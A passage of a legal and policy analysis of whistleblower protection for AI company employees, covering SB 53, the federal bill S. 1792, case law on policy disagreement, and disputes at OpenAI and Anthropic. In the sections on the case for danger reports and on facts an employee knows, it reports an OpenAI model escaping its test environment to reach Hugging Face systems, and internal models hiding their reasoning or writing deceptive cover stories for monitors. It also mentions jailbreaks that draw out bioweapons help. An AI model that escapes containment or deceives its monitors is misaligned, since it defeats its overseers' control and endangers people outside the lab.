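In their comments to California's expert advisers, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) warned against protecting reports of danger only when a company has broken its own policies. They argued that this rule would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 reduces the problem by requiring large developers to have a framework and by protecting reports of danger separately, but it still gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

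### The federal bill and its relatives

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at AI companies of any size. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a jury if the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days. An employee who won would get double back pay, and no contract or arbitration agreement could waive her rights.

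The bill protects reports of two kinds of "AI violation". The first is a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. A company that broke only its published framework under SB 53 would not have violated federal law, since SB 53 is a state law. The second is "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI to national security, public health or public safety. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so the allergy chatbot could qualify.

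The bill separately protects reports of a security failure that "could potentially allow" someone to steal state-of-the-art AI technology. For these reports, the danger need not be substantial or specific. An engineer who objects that managers chose weak protection for the model's files may therefore have an easier claim than one who objects that managers released a model likely to hurt people.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also tried to attach the proposal to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their amendment, number 6115, among more than 200 senators submitted on June 24. The Senate ordered it to lie on the table, which means it was on file but the Senate had not taken it up. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) called the amendment's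 protections nearly identical to those in S. 1792 and thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October, and compares it with a version from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Congress had still not finished the bill on November 17, when *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged lawmakers to pass it. The amendment will have no effect unless Congress includes it in the final text.

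Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes it as a way to turn leading state laws on AI transparency, auditing and whistleblower retaliation into national standards. The draft defines many of the same terms as SB 53, including "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". If its whistleblower rules follow SB 53 closely, employees across the country would gain protection for reporting the largest dangers, but not gross mismanagement or smaller dangers.

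The draft would also restrict some state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported in June that many observers did not expect the proposal to get out of committee, and Sayidali and colleagues still described it as a draft in August.

### Does "appropriately" bring back the debate?

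Under *Chambers*, a federal employee can report a substantial and specific danger even if her superiors knew about it and lawfully accepted it. S. 1792 also uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger," but it defines the violation as the company's failure to respond appropriately. The bill therefore makes the quality of management's decision part of the danger test again, after the Federal Circuit removed it in 2008.

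In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a paper for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and another research group, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to delete the phrase. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, which they say no comparable statute requires. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so courts might need years to settle what the term means. In the meantime, a company could point to any response, "however cosmetic or insufficient", and say that the employee had no protection.

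These are good reasons to delete the phrase, though it might be less harmful than the non-debatable standard. Suppose testers find that a new model can plan attacks on water treatment plants. Managers release the model with a filter that blocks 90 of every 100 dangerous requests. An engineer tells a regulator that letting the other ten through is unacceptable. Outside experts are evenly split on whether the filter is good enough.

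A whistleblower who considers the response inadequate would lose under *White* if experts were evenly split, because reasonable people disagree. S. 1792 protects her if she "reasonably believes" that the conduct is an AI violation, and the even split is evidence that her belief is reasonable. The Federal Circuit based its strict standard on the word "gross", which the bill does not contain, so a judge applying the bill would have no reason to require that the error be beyond debate.

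Judges have not always been careful about this, as the Board's first *Chambers* decision showed. A judge could similarly decide that "appropriately" leaves the choice of response to managers unless that choice is indefensible. The employee would then have to win a policy argument to report a danger.

The phrase also creates a timing problem. Suppose the engineer is the first to discover what the model can do and immediately tells her supervisor. Managers did not know, so they have not yet failed to respond. Read literally, the bill does not protect her first warning, which is the one most likely to prevent harm. A sensible judge would look for a way around that result, but the WPA's wording would avoid the problem.

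The phrase has a plausible purpose. A company that is already fixing a danger may reasonably not want staff sending confidential details to several agencies. But the company could ask employees to work with the people fixing the problem without having the power to fire those who tell the government.

### The case for protecting reports of danger

The main argument for a danger standard is that the law lags behind new technology. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, compared AI with Napster, a music-sharing service that began in 1999, when nobody knew for certain whether it was legal. Courts were still working out the rules for similar services in 2005. They also described a company whose tests show that its model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, misstates its test results in public,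 and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a law the company had broken, but an employee could not count on that when deciding whether to speak.

During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues asked whether current law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and told the government, and concluded that it is unclear. SB 53 might not have protected her because, although the model evaded control, she would also have needed to foresee more than 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage.

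Some states already protect workers in every industry who report dangers. LawAI pointed out that Illinois protects an employee with a good faith belief that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Sayidali and colleagues wrote that most state laws protect only reports of illegality, "except New York", though by LawAI's account Illinois is another exception. An engineer in Chicago may therefore be protected when she reports a danger that a colleague in San Francisco, where most leading developers are based, could report with protection only if it were illegal or catastrophic.

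The experience of these states and of the federal civil service makes it harder to argue that the standard is unworkable, but employees may still find it hard to meet. Sayidali and colleagues are right that the standard does not require a catastrophe, but Herman and Standley both lost because their warnings depended on events they could not show were likely. Bullock and Arnold accepted that S. 1792 would probably not protect reports about "highly speculative future harms", and many of the worst fears about AI concern harms of that kind.

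### Trade secrets, workplace disputes and managerial freedom

Some of the most detailed objections come from people who favour these laws. LawAI warned that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. Criminals or foreign governments might also learn from a public warning how to reproduce a dangerous capability. LawAI proposed limiting who may receive the information, for example to a secure government office. S. 1792 partly follows this approach by leaving out the press and watchdog groups as recipients, though it allows reports to any member of Congress.

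An employee who follows the rules may still face a trade secret claim. According to LawAI, a 2016 federal statute gives immunity to someone who confidentially reveals a trade secret to the government, but only to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law". A danger may not count as a violation. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so a company could argue that handing over secret test results about a legal product was unlawful. The employee could reply that the bill calls an inadequate response to a danger an "AI violation". But the bill does not forbid inadequate responses, so this argument might not succeed, and an express immunity would be safer.

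Another concern is that ordinary disputes at work will become whistleblower cases. The Senior Executives Association raised it about federal employees in 2003, and it applies even more to AI safety teams, whose members are paid to argue about risk. If every objection to a supervisor were a protected disclosure, almost any dismissed safety researcher could point to one. The requirement that a danger be substantial and specific excludes many such claims, and the company can still win by proving that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. But it would have to prove this in a lawsuit, and a small company may prefer to settle even a weak claim.

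Business groups might also object that managers should be free to decide which risks to take. Senator Chuck Grassley has answered a version of this objection, saying that he believes in free enterprise and sees the government as "legitimately a referee" within it, according to his office. Bullock and Arnold made the stronger point that S. 1792 would not require companies to test their models or delay a release. Managers could still accept a danger, but could not punish someone for reporting it to the authorities.

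That does limit managers, because they may have to keep an employee they no longer trust to help carry out the decision. Even so, Bullock and Arnold reported in mid-2025 that the bill had met no substantial opposition from industry. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports substantial opposition to the Great American AI Act from industry, labour and civil society groups. Because that draft covers so much else, it is unclear how much of the opposition concerns its whistleblower terms.

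### Should these laws add gross mismanagement?

Also protecting reports of gross mismanagement would help most when a company has not looked for a danger. Suppose managers cancel all safety testing of a new model. An engineer cannot describe a specific danger, because the tests that might have revealed one were never run. If no federal law requires the tests, she has no violation to report under S. 1792 either. Releasing a powerful model without any testing would still be a very clear management failure.

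However, the Board's definition concerns harm to an agency's mission, which Congress and the President largely set. A private company's owners and directors can decide that its mission is to grow quickly. If the untested model sells well, the managers may have served that mission while endangering the public. The contractor statutes avoid this problem by tying gross mismanagement to a federal contract. An AI law could instead tie it to the company's handling of serious risks to the public.

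Even then, judges would probably apply *White* to the word "gross", as the Eleventh Circuit did for contractors. The engineer would be protected if managers cancelled all testing, since hardly anyone would defend that, but probably not if they cut it from eight weeks to two and a few qualified people thought two was enough. Judges might also apply the strict standard to danger reports under the same statute, as the Board did in Chambers's case. Congress could prevent this by stating that a debatable decision can still be gross mismanagement, but companies would then have good reason to fear lawsuits over every contested release.

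Congress would probably do more good by replacing "failure to appropriately respond" with a separate, narrower protection for an employee who reports that her company has not carried out the safety tests it publicly promised. SB 53 comes close to this for large developers in California. It gives the employee a written standard to point to, and she does not have to prove that her managers' judgment was indefensible.

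## Would a dispute over AI safety tradeoffs count as policy disagreement?

No court appears to have decided whether an employee who objects to an AI company's safety tradeoff is reporting wrongdoing or only disagreeing with policy. The WPA does not cover private AI workers, and Congress has not passed the bill written for them. A judge would therefore have to apply, by analogy, tests that the Board and the courts developed for civil servants, or rely on new AI laws with almost no case law behind them.

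Three disputes at leading AI companies and a hypothetical case from LawAI show how those tests would probably work.

### An executive who opposed "adult mode"

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to adults. He answered critics by saying the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

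Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive at OpenAI, opposed the plan. She also criticized the company's guardrails against child exploitation, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI fired her in January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, and that her departure had nothing to do with the concerns she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone. In March, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

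If Beiermeister had said only that a chatbot should not offer erotica, she would lose under the non-debatable standard, because many reasonable people think adults may read what they like. OpenAI's later retreat would not change that, since White lost even though the Air Force also abandoned its college standards.

Her objection to the guardrails is more promising. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), a machine-written summary in an international database of AI incidents, age-verification failures could have let millions of minors reach explicit content. Suppose an employee knows that the age check wrongly passes one minor in ten, and that a million minors use the product. She can then say that about 100,000 children will get through at launch, which addresses the likelihood and timing of the harm. Whether the harm is of the right kind is less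 certain, because the successful danger cases mostly involved physical injury. OpenAI's advisers had warned of suicides linked to chatbots, which would help her.

This would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, because it involves no weapon, autonomous crime or loss of control. The state's general whistleblower law might protect her if she reasonably believed that weak guardrails would cause the company to break the laws on child abuse material. The federal bill, S. 1792, could cover the age check, but OpenAI delayed the launch twice and could call each delay an appropriate response.

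Sayidali and colleagues wrote that almost no one can prove Beiermeister's firing was retaliation. That is too pessimistic for a law modelled on the WPA, under which close timing can help show that an employee's objections led to her firing. By their account, OpenAI fired Beiermeister within weeks of her objections. Unless a judge classified those objections as policy disagreement, the company would have to justify the firing, and a jury could hear the evidence about the alleged discrimination.

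### Resignations and the "Right to Warn"

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever (Fortune, 2024). He said that safety culture and processes at the company had "taken a back seat to shiny products". By August, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left over a period of months (Fortune, 2024).

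Leike resigned, so he had no dismissal to challenge. If OpenAI had fired him for that remark, he would have been in much the same position as the environmental employee in the Senate's 1978 example, who complains that an agency is not doing enough. How much a company should spend on safety instead of products is debatable, and he named no danger that a listener could check.

The loss of half the safety staff is a fact, and it resembles the staff cuts in *Swanson*, where the Board ordered a hearing. But OpenAI's researchers left voluntarily, so an employee would have to argue that managers let it happen and say which work stopped as a result. A complaint about computing power would be easier to check. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the Superalignment team's problem over four years. An employee with records of what the team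 received could compare them with that promise.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The AI Whistleblower Initiative's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* traces the letter to Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. By refusing, he risked nearly $2 million in shares, about 85 percent of his family's net worth, to keep his right to criticise the company. OpenAI later said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares.

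The letter described risks ranging from misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for calling the company reckless without offering many details. Under the danger factors, this omission would defeat a claim. The gravity of extinction would not make up for it, just as the gravity of suicide did not help Herman, the prison psychologist, when he gave no reason to expect one.

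The criticism is a little unfair, since the signers' main grievance was that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving details. Kokotajlo said he was still bound by the one he signed when he joined. Standley had the same problem with classified information about nuclear detection. The signers were also asking for a new rule more than they were reporting a particular danger. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that they wanted companies not to punish people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 protects such disclosures.

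### Anthropic drops its commitments to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had promised to hold back more capable models if its safety measures did not keep up, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Suppose an Anthropic engineer tells a regulator that this change is reckless. She is criticising a policy. A company may lawfully change a voluntary promise, and reasonable people can argue that a pause by one developer achieves little while its rivals carry on, or that a safety promise matters most when competitors are tempted to ignore theirs. She would lose under *White*. She would probably also lose under *Chambers*, because changing a rule does not injure anyone by itself. To succeed, she would have to identify a model that the old rule would have stopped and explain what that model could do.

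SB 53 lets a company amend its safety framework, so the order of events could decide a case. If a company released a model that its framework prohibited and removed the prohibition only afterward, an employee who reported the release would be reporting a violation. If the company removed the prohibition before the release, the employee would only be objecting to the change.

Dropping a commitment also makes later complaints harder to prove. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". An employee cannot show that the company has broken this statement, because it only describes what the company may do. The company may well mean it, and it said it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to allow for more security.

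### Tests that show a model can help with bioweapons

LawAI imagined a company whose safety tests show that a model, "with a little jailbreaking", can give extremely effective help to someone trying to make biological weapons. Jailbreaking means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government.

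This employee has the best claim of the four under *White*, though not a certain one. If the company did nothing after seeing the results, few reasonable people would defend the release. But if it added a filter, watched for suspicious accounts and consulted two biologists who thought the remaining risk acceptable, its lawyers could argue that the decision was debatable.

Her case is stronger under the danger test. She can name the model, the test, the method of bypassing the safeguards and the kind of weapon. The company would answer that harm still depends on someone wanting to build the weapon, obtaining the materials and succeeding, and that Standley lost a case that depended on a similar chain of events. But Standley gave no figures, while her tests provide evidence for part of the chain. Braga, the armour designer, could not say which soldier would step on a mine either, although mines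 were certainly in use. A judge would probably protect her, unless the judge required evidence of an actual plot.

When LawAI wrote, California law protected this employee only if the company had broken some law. SB 53 has since closed much of that gap, because it covers both this kind of risk and the staff who assess it. She would still need reasonable cause to believe that the harm could reach the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties, but that is easy to believe of a biological weapon. S. 1792 would also protect her if the company had done nothing. If the company had added a filter, the dispute would be over whether the filter was an appropriate response.

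| Dispute | Wrong beyond debate? | Substantial and specific danger? | SB 53 | S. 1792, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult mode | No | Possibly, for the age check and child-safety guardrails | Not a catastrophic risk | Possibly |
| The 2024 complaints about OpenAI | No | No, too general | No | No |
| Anthropic's dropped commitments | No | Not without a particular model | Only if the company broke its framework or hid the change | Not without a particular danger |
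| Model that helps with bioweapons | Perhaps | Probably | Probably, for safety staff | Probably |

### Twelve objections from a staff of forty

Employees in these disputes often point out that many colleagues agree with them. Suppose 12 of the 40 safety staff at an AI company sign a letter objecting to the release of a new model. Managers release the model and fire the engineer who wrote the letter.

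Twelve out of 40 is 30 percent, only slightly more than the share of colleges known to have complained in *White*. The Federal Circuit did not consider that share broad agreement. A judge who followed that decision would also count the silence of the other 28 against the engineer. Even if she could show that ten of them privately shared her view, she would have 22 out of 40, or 55 percent, which would still fall far short of showing that the error was beyond debate.

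The total may also include people who object for different reasons. If five signers think the testing was too short, four distrust the filter and three would oppose releasing any model this capable, then no objection has the support of more than one in eight safety employees. Some of the colleges' letters in *White* had the same weakness.

The total could also understate the engineer's case. Suppose only eight of the 40 specialize in biological weapons, and seven of those eight signed because of the filter. Most of the other staff may know too little about biology to assess the filter. A judge ought to give much more weight to seven of eight specialists than to 12 of 40 employees, though the company would call the eighth specialist as its witness.

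Under the danger test, the number of signatures hardly matters. Suppose the letter reports that testers used a simple jailbreak to ask for help with a dangerous virus 200 times, and that the filter failed 30 times, or in 15 percent of attempts. One engineer could report that figure alone and have a good claim. A letter that only called the release reckless would not make the danger specific, even with 40 signatures. If the company's published framework limited filter failures to 5 percent of attempts, the engineer could also report a violation under SB 53.

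The signatures would help the engineer most under S. 1792, where she needs only a reasonable belief that the company failed to respond appropriately. The agreement of twelve qualified colleagues is some evidence that her belief is reasonable. The 28 others do not show that it is unreasonable because, as the Eleventh Circuit noted in *Fuerst*, colleagues may be protecting their own jobs.

### Why a judge might call these disputes policy

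Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say the companies should stop training new models. Staff have also discussed keeping future models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

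The critics themselves disagree about what to do, which gives a company's lawyer very strong evidence that the matter is debatable. An engineer who wants to keep a model internal would face colleagues who think that choice is dangerous too. A judge has no obvious way to tell which of them is right, and making the decision is the executives' job.

The benefits are also real. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. If a model can do that, keeping it from hospitals and laboratories also does harm, and safety reports don't count the people who never get a treatment as a result. Weighing such a benefit against a risk is the kind of judgment that *White* leaves to managers.

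Many of the worst harms are also uncertain and may be distant. One researcher told Mills that if companies make models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This is a prediction about systems that do not yet exist. The law's categories may not cover such harms even if they occur. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst quoted in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, doubted that "public health" would clearly cover an AI system's powers of persuasion or more exotic risks.

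These arguments are strong against a claim of gross mismanagement but much weaker against a report of danger. Since *Chambers*, a split among experts does not defeat the claim of an employee who describes a substantial and specific danger. The uncertainty of the harm still matters, but a judge has to assess it separately for each danger. For example, misuse of a model already on sale is less speculative than deception by a model that nobody has built.

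### What an employee knows that is not opinion

Mills's sources also described facts. Researchers told her that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely, or had written a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An engineer with the record of a test in which this happened can say which model it was, what it did and which monitor missed it. Her managers may disagree with her about what to do next, but that doesn't make the record a matter of opinion.

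She is then in much the same position as the Senate's reactor engineer. She can show that a safeguard did not do what it was supposed to do. The same holds when a company departs from its own published rule, because anyone can compare the rule with what happened.

An incident at OpenAI shows how a specific allegation differs from a complaint about culture. In a letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan wrote that in 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, then unreleased, in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft denied this at first, but reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee's report and press scrutiny. The claim concerns whether the board had approved the model, so a listener can understand it without having a view on the right balance between profit and safety.

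The employee would still have to connect such a fact to a violation or a danger, because testing without a board's approval may break no law and hurt no one. Similarly, a model that deceives a monitor in a sealed laboratory endangers nobody outside it. But according to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. An employee who reports that the same weakness remains in a company's test environment can therefore point to harm that has already occurred, as Chambers did with the traffic accidents.

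Employees can also report facts selectively. If a model passed 49 tests and failed one, a report that mentions only the failure may mislead. The disinterested observer test partly addresses this, because the observer also knows whatever the employee knew or could readily learn. An engineer who had seen all 50 results could not rely on the one failure unless it was serious on its own.

### Whose mission?

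A judge who applied the idea of gross mismanagement to a company would have to decide what the company's mission is. If the owners only want growth, a reckless release may serve that mission.

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes how the company's restructuring tied its business to that mission. A nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the business, and the business must consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security.

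Under the *Swanson* definition, an OpenAI employee could argue that a release likely to hurt the public threatens the mission directly. She would not have to show that it would also hurt the company. But the mission is broad enough for both sides to invoke. Altman could say that humanity benefits when more people get a useful model sooner, and the Board's first *Chambers* decision suggests that a judge might let the company's leaders decide what the mission requires.

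The rule about which considerations count may be more useful to her. Suppose she has an email in which a manager shortens the safety tests to meet a quarterly sales target. The email suggests that the manager considered something the rule excludes, so she does not have to show that the release was unwise. Whether this violates the law would depend on the legal force of the restructuring agreements. It would at least depart from a written requirement, which is easier to report than a bad decision.

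### When different words change the result

The OpenAI employees who lost patience in 2024 eventually presented much the same grievance as an alleged violation of law. The open letter in June said that AI companies were not telling the public enough about serious risks. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that regulates investment markets, alleging that the company's nondisclosure agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators. According to AIWI, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took direct action on the complaint.

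The same can be done with most safety complaints, provided the employee has the facts.

| First wording | Second wording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "We are rushing this release." | "Our framework promises eight weeks of tests, and we ran two." | An opinion about speed becomes a possible violation of SB 53 |
| "The filter is not good enough." | "The filter failed in 30 of 200 attempts to get help with a virus." | A judgment about quality becomes evidence of a specific danger |
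| "Leadership puts money first." | "My manager gave a federal agency the old test score for the new model." | A complaint about motives becomes a report about a federal contract |

Protection depends heavily on phrasing, which may seem wrong and does favour employees who have talked to a lawyer, but the second version in each row also contains a fact a regulator could act on. An employee who has only the first version may still be right about the company, and she could often find the missing fact by asking for the test results before she writes.

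Rewording a complaint does not always help. An employee who objects to building more capable AI at all has no test result she could cite to show a specific danger. SB 53 covers safety employees who report catastrophic risk, and an engineer who works on a model's speed is not one of them, however she words her report.

Wording also cannot protect a disclosure made to the wrong person. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that outsiders did not yet know exactly what the researchers had shared, though some of it reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Representative Greg Casar said the company seemed to be firing whistleblowers.

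The three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's leadership on October 8. They argued that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company said a thorough investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

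Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quoted, had no firm opinion on the firings. But he said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups, and that the law probably should not protect them. The WPA, by contrast, protects many disclosures to newspapers. An AI company employee who takes proof of a grave danger to an outside expert first may not be protected.

That is awkward for researchers, because outside experts may be best able to tell them whether a result is dangerous. Nolan pointed out that AI companies had themselves begun inviting outside groups in, and Korbak said he had been OpenAI's technical contact for one group's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The company can reasonably insist on choosing who sees the design of its systems, but if only the company can choose, it also decides which of its critics get the evidence.

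### What OpenAI promises beyond the law

OpenAI's own rules protect more complaints than any of these laws. The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January allows staff to raise any good-faith concern that the company's technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society". Examples include weak safeguards, gaps in launch processes and failure to follow the company's safety framework. The policy prohibits retaliation, and an employee acts in good faith if she reasonably believes that the concern needs more attention. The concern does not have to involve a substantial or specific danger or an indefensible decision.

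This differs considerably from the company's earlier policy, which described AI safety concerns as violations of laws, regulations or company policies (OpenAI, 2024). Under the new wording, Leike's complaint about priorities would qualify if he raised it internally, as would the letter from the 12 safety staff. Beiermeister's objections would probably qualify too, but the old version may have applied when she spoke, because OpenAI issued the new one on January 12, the same month it fired her.

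In the policy, the company also asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it made that decision with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". These criteria are close to the Canadian test of a balanced and informed process.

When an employee escalates a safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team reviews it with experts. The team may send it to senior leaders or a board committee, or may conclude that it "raises a business or policy decision" that the right people are already handling. That conclusion ends the review but not the employee's protection from retaliation, which depends on her good faith. Under the WPA, it would end her protection too. Canada's law, like OpenAI's policy, separates the handling of a concern from the protection of the person who raised it, as Agnaou's reprisal case showed.

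The policy also lists gross mismanagement, without defining it, as an example of financial misconduct, alongside evading accounting procedures. Elsewhere it encourages employees to speak up when a decision raises concerns about "our ability to carry out our mission", which is much closer to the Board's definition of gross mismanagement.

Employees may also take concerns to Congress, regulators or the California attorney general without telling OpenAI first. The policy does not list the press or private groups, and it treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. It notes that the law may protect public disclosures by staff in the European Union in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public interest.

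Trade secrecy can still limit what staff report to the government. OpenAI (2026) wrote when announcing the policy that staff may not reveal trade secrets except in disclosures the law protects. An engineer could therefore describe her concern to a regulator under the policy, but she might need SB 53 or another law to protect her if she handed over secret test results.

Enforcement is the larger difficulty. AIWI warns that internal policies do not create enforceable rights unless they say so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. If OpenAI punished an engineer for raising a concern that no statute covers, she could show that it had broken its promise, but she might have no legal claim.
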